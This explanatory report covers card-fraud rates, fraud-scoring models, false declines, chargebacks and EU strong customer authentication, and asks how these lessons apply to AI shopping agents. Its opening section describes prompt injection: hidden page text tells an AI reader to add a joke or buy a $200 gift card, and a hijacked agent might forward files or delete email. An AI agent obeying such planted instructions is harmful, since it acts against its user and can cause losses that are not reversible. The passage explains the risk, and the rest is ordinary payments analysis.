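# Card-payment fraud detection, reversible payments and the case of hijacked AI agents

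## What does a card fraud rate in basis points measure?

Payment card fraud is the use of a payment card or its details to take money or goods without the cardholder's permission. Banks and card networks screen payments for fraud automatically, but some gets through every year. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the card industry trade publication the Nilson Report, put the worldwide loss in 2024 at $33.41 billion on $51.92 trillion of card volume, or 6.43 cents for every $100. Card volume still rose by 1 percent that year.

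AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, email, files or a payment account. Some agents can shop. *Fraud Costs Financial Institutions More Than Money* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, describes how a card issuer can let an AI shopping assistant buy a customer's groceries without giving it the card details. An agent like this reads web pages that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an AI system reads and the system follows them against its user's wishes.

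A user might ask an agent to summarize a banana bread recipe from a site whose owner has hidden white text on the white page, telling any AI that reads it to finish with a joke about penguins. The user gets the recipe and then a penguin joke. This is harmless, but an attacker could use the same trick to ask for a $200 gift card, and an agent that complied would be hijacked.

### The path of one payment

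Suppose a customer buys a $64 pair of shoes online. That is about the average US debit card payment made without the physical card in 2023, which was $63.96 according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The customer is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and approves or declines each payment. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and acquirer and sets the rules they follow.

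When the customer presses the pay button, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer. The acquirer passes them to the network, and the network passes them to the issuer. The issuer checks the account, judges whether the payment looks fraudulent, and sends an approval or refusal back by the same route. This step, called authorization, usually takes a few seconds. Even if the payment is approved, the merchant has not yet received any money.

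Clearing comes next. The merchant submits the final record of the sale, often when it ships the shoes, and the acquirer and the network pass it to the issuer. In settlement, which follows, the issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the merchant, less fees. The largest fee is interchange, which the acquirer pays to the issuer. It averaged 34 cents per US debit payment in 2023.

Dual-message networks authorize and clear a payment with separate messages. Single-message networks do both with one message, and traditionally they carried payments that the cardholder confirmed with a PIN. The two types are less distinct now, but the industry still sorts its statistics by type.

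These steps determine which payments enter a fraud rate. The Federal Reserve counts only settled purchases, which excludes payments that the issuer declined and authorizations that never cleared. If the issuer's screening blocks a payment made with a stolen card number, that attempt does not appear in the figures. Payments that a bank later reversed through a chargeback, the network procedure for disputed payments, are still included. The rate therefore measures the fraud that got past the defenses, not the total that criminals attempted.

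### From dollars to basis points

A basis point is one hundredth of one percent, so a fraud rate of ten basis points means $10 lost per $10,000 spent. Publishers use different units. Cents per $100 equal basis points, so Nilson's 6.43 cents is 6.43 basis points. A rate of 0.033 percent is 3.3 basis points. Australian figures are in cents per $1,000, and dividing them by ten gives basis points.

The usual fraud rate divides the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments, but the rate can also be calculated by number of payments. Among the US issuers that the Federal Reserve surveyed, 0.108 percent of debit payments in 2023 were fraudulent, or 10.8 basis points by count. The average fraud cost $78, which came to 8.6 cents per payment when spread across all payments. The average payment was $48.86, so the rate by value was 17.6 basis points. The rate by value is higher because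 thieves spend more per purchase than cardholders do.

### Why the published rates differ

Three rates are often cited, one from Nilson, one from the Federal Reserve and one from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The EBA and ECB report covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but its totals don't include Liechtenstein.

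| Publisher | Cards covered | Who reports | Year | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilson Report | Credit, debit, prepaid, store and cash-machine cards worldwide | Survey of financial institutions and card businesses | 2024 | 6.4 |
| Federal Reserve | Debit and prepaid cards from US issuers with at least $10 billion in assets | 166 issuers, under a legal duty | 2023 | 17.6 |
| EBA and ECB | Cards issued in the EEA, wherever the holder uses them | Payment providers, through national authorities | 2024 | 3.3 |

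In the table, the fraud rate for American debit cards is five times the rate for European cards. Some of that gap is real, but the three publishers also measure different things.

One difference between the sources is how they treat cash withdrawals. The $51.92 trillion in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2025) includes them as well as purchases. The Federal Reserve excludes cash-machine withdrawals. The EBA and ECB report withdrawals separately, with a fraud rate of only 1.0 basis point. Including those withdrawals in the European card figure would lower it from 3.3 basis points to about 2.7, without any reduction in fraud.

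The publishers also differ on whose losses they count. Nilson lists issuers, merchants, and the processors that serve merchants and cash machines, but not cardholders. The Federal Reserve counts the losses of all parties, including cardholders, which total 17.6 basis points. Issuers bear just under 5 of those basis points, so a bank describing its own losses and a regulator describing everyone's could correctly give different rates for the same cards.

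The Nilson and Federal Reserve fraud rates can be compared for the United States in 2023. According to the Nilson Report's *Issue 1276* (2024), cards issued in the United States made up 25.29 percent of world card volume that year and 42.32 percent of fraud losses. With a world rate of 6.58 basis points, this implies a rate of about 11 basis points for American cards, compared with the Federal Reserve's 17.6. Excluding cardholders' losses lowers the Federal Reserve figure to 13.8, which closes more than half of the gap. Credit cards, cash withdrawals and smaller banks, all of which Nilson includes, probably account for much of the rest, but the published numbers are not detailed enough to separate their effects cleanly. The Federal Reserve also cautions that the large issuers in its survey may not be typical.

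The American rate also rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.5 in 2021, then barely changed through 2023. Over roughly the same years, shopping moved online, and so did fraud once chips had made cards harder to copy.

### Fraud and the losses left after recovery

The value of fraud is the total of all fraudulent payments. The loss is what somebody still bears after the banks have recovered what they can. In the EEA in 2024, reported card losses (€1.329 billion) were higher than card fraud (€1.294 billion), even though recoveries should make losses the smaller number.

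The explanation is mostly timing. Payment providers report a loss for the period in which they book it, which may be later than the period of the theft. They also ignore any refund from an insurer. The growth rates that the EBA and ECB give (4 percent for card fraud, 29 percent for card losses) imply that 2023 losses were around €1.03 billion on fraud of about €1.24 billion. Losses therefore rose from roughly 83 percent of fraud in 2023 to 103 percent in 2024. It seems unlikely that recovery fell that fast, although the two authorities suspect that, across all payment types, providers recovered less in 2024 than in 2023. Either way, dividing one year's losses by the same year's fraud is a poor way to work out how much money is recovered.

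Nilson describes its totals as gross losses, which suggests that it does not subtract later recoveries. A headline rate such as 6.4 basis points is therefore best read as a measure of how much fraud occurred, not how much any particular bank or shop finally lost.

### What an average conceals

The 17.6 basis points for American debit cards is an overall figure for three groups with very different fraud rates. Single-message debit payments lost 6.7 basis points to fraud in 2023 and dual-message debit payments lost 17.9. Prepaid cards, which hold money loaded in advance, lost 312.6, or more than $3 in every $100. Most of the prepaid losses came from lost and stolen cards.

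Even the prepaid figure averages over very different programs. Counting only the losses that issuers absorbed, the Federal Reserve found a mean of 133 basis points when it weighted issuers by their number of transactions. The median issuer lost 4.4 basis points, and three quarters of issuers lost 23.4 or less. A few prepaid programs with many transactions had very high fraud rates, while most programs had rates similar to those of ordinary debit.

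Among card payments, fraud rates differ most between in-person and remote purchases. Remote, or card-not-present, payments are made without the physical card, usually online but also by telephone or mail order. Card-not-present fraud typically involves stolen card details. In the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was 9.1 basis points for remote card payments and 0.7 for in-person ones. Remote payments made up 28 percent of card spending and about 83 percent of card fraud.

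Americans' greater use of online shopping explains only a little of the gap between the US fraud rate of 17.6 basis points and the European rate of 3.3. Card-not-present payments made up 47.5 percent of US debit spending in 2023. If Europeans shopped in that proportion, with their own fraud rates unchanged in each channel, their overall rate would be about 4.7 basis points.

American fraud rates are also higher when each channel is compared separately. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026), calculated in-person fraud rates for 2023. The rate for American debit cards, excluding prepaid, was 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message networks, compared with 1.0 for credit and debit cards together in Australia and 0.7 in the EEA. The gap was narrower for card-not-present payments,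 where the rate was 19.2 basis points in Australia, 10.3 in the EEA, and higher than Australia's on both types of American network. The comparison is not exact, because the American figures exclude credit cards and the others include them, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in the rates for in-person payments.

Fraud rates also vary within Europe. In 2024 the rate was 5.7 basis points for French cards and 1.3 for Polish cards. When a European card was used to pay someone outside the EEA, the fraud rate was 17 times the rate for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB link this to the European requirement that payers prove their identity with two independent factors, which often does not apply when the payee is outside the EEA.

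Australian data show the same pattern for cross-border payments. Evans and McGregor (2026), in *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, written for the payments industry body AusPayNet, reported an overall fraud rate of 7.2 basis points for the year to June 2025. The rate for card-not-present payments was 7.5 basis points at Australian merchants and 107.5 at overseas merchants. Online purchases from overseas merchants made up 3 percent of spending on Australian cards and 52 percent of the fraud. Evans and McGregor attribute this to security rules that the industry can enforce on merchants in Australia but not abroad.

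The rate also depends on which twelve months it covers. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024* shows the Australian rate rising from 7.0 basis points in 2023 to 7.9 in 2024, while Evans and McGregor, whose years end in June, show it falling from 7.8 to 7.2. The two periods overlap by half a year. A change of less than one basis point is weak evidence that fraud is getting better or worse.

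All of these rates, including the prepaid one, come from card systems that kept operating even though banks and merchants knew some payments would be fraudulent. A thief with a stolen card number can usually get goods or cash, and the bank has a procedure for dealing with the payment afterwards. A hijacked agent might also spend money, but it might forward a private file or delete a year of email, and chargebacks don't cover those actions. Why do banks, merchants and cardholders tolerate card fraud at these rates, and do their reasons still apply when an AI agent has followed a stranger's instructions?

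## How does machine scoring decide which card payments to approve?

Banks tolerate some fraud partly because they cannot stop all of it without also turning away honest customers. An issuer has a fraction of a second to approve or decline a payment. It can mistakenly approve a fraudulent payment, or it can refuse a genuine one because it looked fraudulent, which is called a false decline. Machine scoring estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, but the issuer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

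### The scoring of one payment

When a customer buys the $64 pair of shoes, the issuer receives a short authorization message with the card number, the amount, the currency, the time, the merchant's name, country and line of business, and how the customer presented the card. The message does not normally list the goods. Issuers that buy the scoring service described in Stripe's *Radar fraud scores for Issuing authorizations* supply similar data, along with the date they created the card.

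A $64 purchase from a shoe shop is not suspicious in itself, so the scoring system compares it with earlier payments on the card to see whether it fits the customer's usual spending. The comparison uses features, which are numbers computed from the raw data as inputs to a model. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give examples from a working system, including the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments per day and the location of the last purchases.

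Features that count recent payments measure velocity, or how fast someone is using the card. Thieves often make several purchases quickly before the bank blocks the card. If the shoes were the fifth online purchase in ten minutes, the velocity features would be unusual even though the price was normal. Location can be just as informative. In an example rule from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.95 if the previous one took place on another continent less than an hour earlier.

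Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how much this kind of context helps. They started with 30 basic features per payment and added 13 that summarized the previous 24 hours, such as total spending in the same country. The additions raised one standard model's score from 0.163 to 0.219, where 1 means catching every fraud without a false alarm.

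Online merchants know things that card-issuing banks often do not, such as which device the customer used and what is in the basket. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft screened purchases from its own store. Microsoft scored each purchase and rejected the riskiest before the bank saw them. The bank then decided whether to approve the rest, and human reviewers checked some of the payments it approved. A refusal at any stage ended the purchase. Microsoft could not give banks its customers' purchase histories, and banks could not tell Microsoft what those customers bought elsewhere.

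Card networks see more payments than any single issuer because they carry payments for thousands of issuers. Visa advertises a risk score that draws on up to 400 attributes of a payment and takes less than a millisecond to compute. The score can use up to two years of the account's history, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. Mastercard's equivalent, described in *Decision Intelligence* (2024), is a number from 001 to 998 that the issuer receives in the authorization message, with a code for the main reason. Mastercard gives a response time of 125 milliseconds for a newer version, Decision Intelligence Pro.

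Some evidence suggests that pooling information helps. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) examined fraud rings, or groups of linked fraudulent payments, in a test with ten institutions. In that test, 39 ring payments took place after another bank had already confirmed the ring. Banks caught 19 of these when acting alone and 28 when sharing information. The numbers are small, but the improvement is in the expected direction.

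The issuer makes the final decision, usually by combining a score with its own rules. Visa sells a tool for writing rules that use Visa's score and more than 70 other details of the payment. An issuer might decline every payment with a very high score, but those with a moderately high score only when the merchant is online and overseas. The issuer also checks for problems unrelated to fraud, such as insufficient funds, which account for 27 percent of all declines according to PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation*.

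Screening continues after approval. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the real-time check has about a hundred milliseconds, which favors simple models that flag only the clearest cases. Slower models then examine the approved payments, and investigators contact the cardholders whose payments look most suspicious. In the system they studied, the bank had blocked only about 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day, so merchants may ship goods before the bank blocks the card.

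### From hand-written rules to foundation models

The simplest detector is a rule that an expert writes by hand. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out, they catch only the tactics that investigators already know. Statistical models instead find patterns in past payments labelled fraudulent or genuine.

Many of these models use decision trees, which sort payments through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is over $500 and whether the customer has used this merchant before. A single tree is crude, so a random forest averages the results of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees work in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

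In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues tested a random forest with 237 features on data from a large multinational bank. On 1.852 million payments not used in training, the model produced 54 percent fewer false positives (genuine payments flagged as fraud) than the bank's existing system. This saved €190,000, or about ten euro cents per payment. The benefits were similar even when the bank refreshed the historical features only every seven days, and refreshing them less often makes real-time scoring much easier to run.

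Neural networks can use more of a card's payment history directly. A recurrent neural network processes the payments in order and carries a running summary from each one to the next. Visa uses this type of network in a separate score for card-not-present payments.

In 2025 and 2026 the two big networks described foundation models for payments, which are large models that a company trains once and uses for many tasks. The training resembles a chatbot's, except that the model predicts a customer's next payment instead of the next word. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, trained one at Visa on payments sampled from 30 million cardholders. They reported that it detected abnormal behavior 111 percent better than Visa's deployed system. When they replaced its main component, a transformer (the design behind modern language models), with an older recurrent network, the gain fell to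 44 percent.

Another Visa model, described in *TransactionGPT* (2025), beat a production model by about 22 percent using around 400 features that engineers had already designed for the task. Versions without those features did 87 to 91 percent worse than the production model, so the new models have not made feature engineering obsolete.

*Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) reports that the company plans to combine its new model with its existing ones. Flinter gave the example of a wedding ring, a rare and expensive purchase that current models often flag by mistake. The new model was better at recognizing such purchases as genuine, though Flinter gave no figures.

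It is hard to tell from these announcements how much fraud the systems catch. Visa withholds the formula behind both percentages and may have compared the two models with different production systems, so 111 percent is not necessarily a better result than 22 percent. The TREASURE test also used stored data from 2020 to 2022, and the model was not yet in full production.

Relative gains are also hard to interpret without a starting point. The technology news site TechInformed repeats Mastercard's 2024 claim that Decision Intelligence Pro would improve fraud detection rates by 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent in some cases. If the detection rate is the share of fraud caught, a 20 percent improvement could mean going from 40 percent to 48, or from 80 to 96, and a 300 percent improvement is possible only where the old system caught a quarter of the fraud or less.

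Some of the $30 billion of fraud that Visa says its score prevents each year may be genuine spending. When an issuer declines a payment, nobody can observe whether the cardholder would have disputed it, and Visa does not explain how it allows for this.

### Why an issuer approves payments it suspects

Suppose the score is good enough to give a probability of fraud, *p*. Let *L* be the loss if the issuer approves a fraud, and *m* the cost of a false decline. Approving the payment costs *pL* on average, and declining it costs (1 − *p*)*m*. The issuer should therefore decline when

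*pL* > (1 − *p*)*m*, which rearranges to *p* > *m* / (*m* + *L*).

If a fraud costs $60 and a false decline costs $3, the threshold for declining a payment is a fraud probability of 3/63, or about 4.8 percent. Suppose 1,000 payments each have a 3 percent chance of being fraudulent. The issuer expects about 30 frauds but can't tell which payments they are. Approving all 1,000 would cost about $1,800, while declining them all would turn away about 970 genuine payments and cost about $2,910. The issuer therefore does better to approve them all.

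The threshold depends heavily on the two costs.

| Loss from an approved fraud (*L*) | Cost of a false decline (*m*) | Decline above |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $3 | 4.8% |
| $60 | $10 | 14.3% |
| $600 | $3 | 0.5% |
| $20 | $3 | 13.0% |

The $600 row shows why a large payment may need to look much safer than a small one to be approved. The $20 row could describe a $60 fraud from which the issuer expects to recover $40. An issuer that can get most of its money back should approve riskier payments, so the possibility of reversing a payment affects whether the issuer approves it.

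Neither cost is easy to measure. The issuer loses its interchange on a false decline, but that averages only 34 cents on a US debit payment. Most of the $3 in the example would have to come from customer service and the chance that an annoyed customer switches to another card. The merchant also loses a sale. An issuer that counts only its own costs would leave that out of *m* and decline more payments than is best for everyone together.

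Issuers have to estimate the chance of fraud from past payments with similar scores, because a raw score is not a probability. A Mastercard score of 900, for example, does not mean a 90 percent chance of fraud. In practice, many issuers set a limit on false declines and catch as much fraud as they can within it. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) recommends judging models this way, and Visa (2024) describes a European client that reduced fraud while keeping to its target false-positive rate. Such a limit still implies a trade-off between *m* and *L*, even if the issuer never writes it down. In doubtful cases, issuers can also ask the customer for extra proof of identity instead of approving or declining the payment immediately.

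### Most alerts are false alarms

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate model can flag more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 0.12 percent of one million payments are fraudulent, an illustrative rate close to the Federal Reserve's figure of 0.108 percent for US debit payments. A model that catches 80 percent of frauds and flags 0.5 percent of genuine payments would flag 960 fraudulent payments and 4,994 genuine ones.

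Of one million payments, 1,200 are fraudulent, and the model catches 960 of them. It also flags 4,994 of the 998,800 genuine payments, for a total of 5,954 alerts. The model's precision, the share of alerts that are frauds, is 16 percent. About five of every six alerts are wrong, even though the model clears 99.5 percent of genuine payments.

It may still be worth declining all 5,954. The table below compares this setting with no screening and with a stricter setting, using the same costs as before ($60 for an approved fraud and $3 for a false decline). The figures for the stricter setting are also invented.

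| Setting | Frauds approved | Genuine payments declined | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,200 | 0 | $72,000 |
| Catches 80% of fraud, flags 0.5% of genuine payments | 240 | 4,994 | $29,382 |
| Catches 90% of fraud, flags 2% of genuine payments | 120 | 19,976 | $67,128 |

The stricter setting halves the remaining fraud but more than doubles the total cost. For each extra fraud it stops, it wrongly declines about 125 more legitimate payments. An issuer that only wanted to minimize fraud would still choose this setting, and would end up little better off than with no screening.

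Because fraud is rare, models also look more precise in published tests than they would be in ordinary use. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* reports a model that caught 28 percent of frauds and flagged 0.17 percent of genuine payments, giving a precision of 85.7 percent. In that test, 3.4 percent of the payments were fraudulent. If only 0.12 percent were fraudulent and the model caught frauds and flagged genuine payments at the same rates, its precision would fall to about 17 percent.

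Real systems seem to be in this range. Wedge and colleagues cite an estimate that one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent.

### How common are false declines?

The evidence on false declines is much thinner than the evidence on fraud. The Federal Reserve's fraud figures leave out declined payments, and most numbers on false declines come from surveys or from companies that sell fraud detection.

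Wedge and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Spanish bank BBVA, cite an estimate that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in a year. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, a consultancy report from around the same time, gives a figure of only one in 15 consumers for 2017. More recently, American Banker's *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* reported a Javelin survey in which one in five consumers said a card payment had been declined for suspected fraud in the previous year. This figure may include correct declines, so it does not show that false declines have tripled since 2017.

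These figures are shares of people, while a model's false-positive rate is a share of payments. Suppose a typical customer makes 300 card payments a year. If issuers declined 0.5 percent of genuine payments, as in the example above, that customer would have one or two false declines a year. If one customer in six has a single false decline a year, the rate is about one in 1,800 payments, or 0.06 percent. Some customers have several, which would push the rate up, but it is probably still well below 0.5 percent. Many alerts presumably lead to a text message or phone call after the payment has gone through.

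The cost of false declines is even less certain. FICO, which sells fraud-scoring software, reports in *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* that the highest-spending 20 percent of accounts had roughly 75 percent of false declines by value. Those accounts also made 70 percent of all spending, so their share of false declines was only slightly out of proportion. Customers may also be more forgiving than the industry fears. In the survey that American Banker reported, 70 percent of people who had experienced a declined payment thought such declines were necessary to prevent fraud.

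Some evidence suggests that models are improving, but the best of it is old. Wedge and colleagues found the 54 percent reduction in a direct comparison with a bank's own system. In Mastercard's *On the right side of AI* (2025), 83 percent of 300 fraud executives agreed that AI had reduced their false positives and customer losses over the previous year. This survey reports the opinions of people who had mostly chosen to buy these systems, and it gives no rates from before or after.

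### Disputes supply the training data

A model can only learn to recognize fraud from labeled past payments, and most fraud labels come from customers. When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the issuer can start a chargeback to recover the money, and the same dispute marks the payment as fraud in the training data. Li and colleagues report that at Microsoft, every purchase entered the database with its fraud label set to "false," and the label changed only if a chargeback arrived.

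*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual delay in identifying a fraudulent payment at nearly a month, because cardholders have to notice the payment and then contact the bank. If customers have so far disputed only half of last week's frauds, the data for that week show half the true fraud rate, and a model trained on them will treat the undisputed frauds as good payments. Waiting a month gives more accurate labels, but by then criminals may have changed tactics.

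The delay can also mislead the people who set the thresholds. Li and colleagues observed that banks and human reviewers rejected more payments when recently reported fraud rose, and fewer when it fell. Because the reports were late, banks and reviewers could be loosening their standards just as a new wave of fraud was starting.

Investigators provide faster labels by contacting cardholders, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that they can check only a few alerts a day. They mainly check payments the model flags, so their labels include few of the frauds it misses. Payments that nobody checks or disputes count as genuine after a set period, often about a month.

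If the issuer declines the payment for the shoes, no dispute will follow to show whether that decision was right. Researchers call the attempt to fill in these missing outcomes reject inference. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for online shopping. An issuer could get direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline, but it would have to pay for the frauds among them.

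Some labels are wrong. Cardholders overlook small frauds, which enter the data as genuine purchases. Others dispute purchases they made, either because they do not recognize the merchant's name on the statement or because they want the goods for free. In a survey by the payment company Adyen, reported by American Banker, more than 44 percent of businesses had experienced disputes of legitimate purchases. The figure is a share of businesses, so it does not measure how many labels are wrong. Each such dispute trains the model to treat ordinary shopping as a sign of fraud.

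Despite these faults, the dispute system gives issuers a steady supply of fraud reports, because cardholders who report fraud can expect to get their money back. Victims have less reason to report fraud when a payment system offers no refund, so the models that screen its payments are likely to have fewer reported frauds to learn from.

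## When is a payer asked for extra proof of identity?

Step-up authentication is the payments industry's term for a request for extra proof of identity. Issuers use it when a payment looks suspicious, and European Union law also requires it for many payments that do not.

### How 3-D Secure works

For online card payments, a request for extra proof usually goes through 3-D Secure, a messaging standard from EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body. This step comes before the authorization request. Suppose the customer buying shoes lives in Germany and the price is €64. According to Verifone's documentation for merchants, the shop's checkout page first sends the purchase details to a 3-D Secure server. The server sends an authentication request to the card network, which forwards it to the issuer. The standard defines over a hundred possible data fields for these messages, according to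 Odom's *Optimising online payment authentication with EMV 3-D Secure*.

The issuer scores the payment and chooses one of two routes. In the frictionless flow, it accepts the customer's identity on the data alone, and the customer notices nothing. In the challenge flow, the customer has to enter a one-time passcode or confirm the purchase in a banking app. The response goes directly to the issuer, which tells the 3-D Secure server whether the customer passed. The merchant then requests authorization as usual, and the issuer can still decline, for example because the account is empty.

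A merchant that does not want its customers interrupted can send the data for information only. The issuer cannot challenge these payments, but the merchant keeps the liability for fraud chargebacks that 3-D Secure normally shifts to the issuer (Broadcom, *Arcot EMV 3DS Recommendations 2H2023*, 2023).

### What a challenge costs

An issuer can also challenge a payment instead of approving or declining it. As before, *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from an approved fraud and *m* the cost of a false decline. Let *s* be the share of frauds that a challenge stops, and *a* the share of genuine customers who give up when challenged. If a customer who gives up costs the issuer as much as a false decline, the three options compare as follows. The last column uses the earlier example of 1,000 payments, each with a 3 percent chance of fraud, where *L* is $60 and *m* is $3, and assumes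 that *s* is 90 percent and *a* is 5 percent.

| Option | Average cost per payment | Cost of 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | *pL* | $1,800 |
| Challenge | *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*am* | $326 |
| Decline | (1 − *p*)*m* | $2,910 |

On these invented figures, a challenge is the cheapest option when the probability of fraud is between about 0.3 and 32 percent. If 20 percent of genuine customers gave up, rather than 5 percent, the range would narrow to about 1.1 to 29 percent.

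The share of people who abandon a challenge therefore matters, but good figures are hard to find. *New Changes Coming in EMV 3-D Secure Version 2.3*, by the payment security software vendor HiTRUST, warns that issuers who rely heavily on challenges spoil the shopping experience and cause more failed transactions, but it gives no numbers. Even a measured abandonment rate would need careful interpretation, because some of the people who give up are thieves who cannot pass the challenge, and some genuine customers try again or pay another way.

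As with false declines, an issuer that ignores the merchant's lost sales will probably challenge more customers than merchants would like.

### Strong customer authentication

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, limits the issuer's choice. It requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which recognizes three kinds of proof:

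- Knowledge is something only the user knows, such as a password.
- Possession is something only the user has, such as a particular phone.
- Inherence is something the user is, such as the owner of a fingerprint.

SCA requires two of these, from different categories. They must also be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not automatically get the other. Keeping them independent takes extra care when the customer shops and approves the payment on the same phone.

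For remote payments, the authentication code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. A criminal who intercepts the code for the €64 payment to the shoe shop cannot use it to send €900 to someone else. If the final price is not yet known, the code covers the maximum amount the payer has agreed to.

A frictionless 3-D Secure payment does not meet this standard because the customer does nothing to prove who they are, so in Europe it needs an exemption. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the same regulation, sets out the conditions.

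| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, and no more than €150 in total or five payments in a row since the last SCA |
| Low-value remote payment | Up to €30, and no more than €100 in total or five payments in a row since the last SCA |
| Transport or parking machine | No limit on the amount |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list, using SCA |
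| Recurring payment | Same amount and payee each time, with SCA for the first |
| Secure corporate process | Not open to consumers, and at least as secure as SCA in the regulator's view |
| Low-risk remote payment | Up to €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

Transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank are exempt too. The requirement does not cover payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a variable monthly bill. Providers do not have to use the exemptions, and a provider that skips SCA is liable for unauthorized payments.

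### How a fraud rate becomes a permission

At €64, the shoes are too expensive for the low-value exemption. Unless the customer has listed the shop as a trusted payee, the provider can skip SCA only under the low-risk exemption, which the regulation calls transaction risk analysis. The provider must check the payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware or a high-risk location. The provider's fraud rate on remote card payments must also be no higher than a reference rate, which depends on the size of the payment.

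| Payment size | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud per payment at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% (13 basis points) | €0.13 |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% (6 basis points) | €0.15 |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% (1 basis point) | €0.05 |

The last column is the reference rate multiplied by the largest payment in the band. The first two limits imply similar losses per payment, while the limit for the largest payments is much stricter.

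The provider calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote card payments by the value of all its remote card payments, including those authenticated with SCA. It uses this one rate for every band. Someone objected, in a question to the EBA, that a single rate would make it much harder for providers to exempt larger payments. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money, so recoveries do not help it keep its exemption.

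Suppose a provider handles €400 million of remote card payments each quarter.

| Quarter | Fraud | Rate in basis points | Exemption limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €220,000 | 5.5 | €250 |
| 2 | €260,000 | 6.5 | €250, but the provider must report to its regulator |
| 3 | €280,000 | 7.0 | €100 |
| 4 | €232,000 | 5.8 | €250, once the provider has notified the regulator and shown its figures |

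In the second quarter, the provider exceeds the 6 basis point limit and must immediately tell the regulator how it plans to bring the rate down. After a second consecutive quarter above the limit, it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. A customer buying a €150 jacket would then face a challenge. The payment for the €64 shoes could still go through without one, because the provider's rate of 7.0 basis points is well below the 13 allowed for small payments. The provider can use the exemption again after one quarter back under the limit.

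An extra €40,000 of fraud per quarter, or one basis point, was enough to push this provider over the limit. A provider near a threshold therefore has a strong reason to prevent a little more fraud. A provider with a rate of 3 basis points has much less reason to, because it is well below the threshold of 6 and well above the threshold of 1.

Issuers and acquirers can both use the exemption, and their limits may differ. Broadcom therefore advises an issuer to check only that the payment is no more than €500 when an acquirer claims the exemption, and not to apply the issuer's own limit.

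### What the new EU regulation would change

The EU plans to replace PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. Agence Europe reported in *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed package on May 5, 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on October 29, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The full Parliament had not yet voted at the start of November.

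Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gave the first half of 2028 as the expected date of application. But the regulation was not yet law in November 2026, so August 2028 now looks like the earliest possible date.

The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps both SCA and dynamic linking. Providers could use two forms of inherence, such as a fingerprint and a face scan, if they showed the regulator that the two are independent. They generally could not make SCA depend on owning a smartphone.

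The text leaves the exemptions to new technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. Those standards will define a low-risk payment and set out how fraud rates are allocated between issuers and acquirers, so the current limits of 13, 6 and 1 basis points could change.

### Does authentication reduce fraud?

In 2024, providers applied strong customer authentication (SCA) to 40 percent of electronic card payments by number and 64 percent by value, according to the EBA and ECB. The share by number is lower largely because people make many small contactless payments in shops. Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

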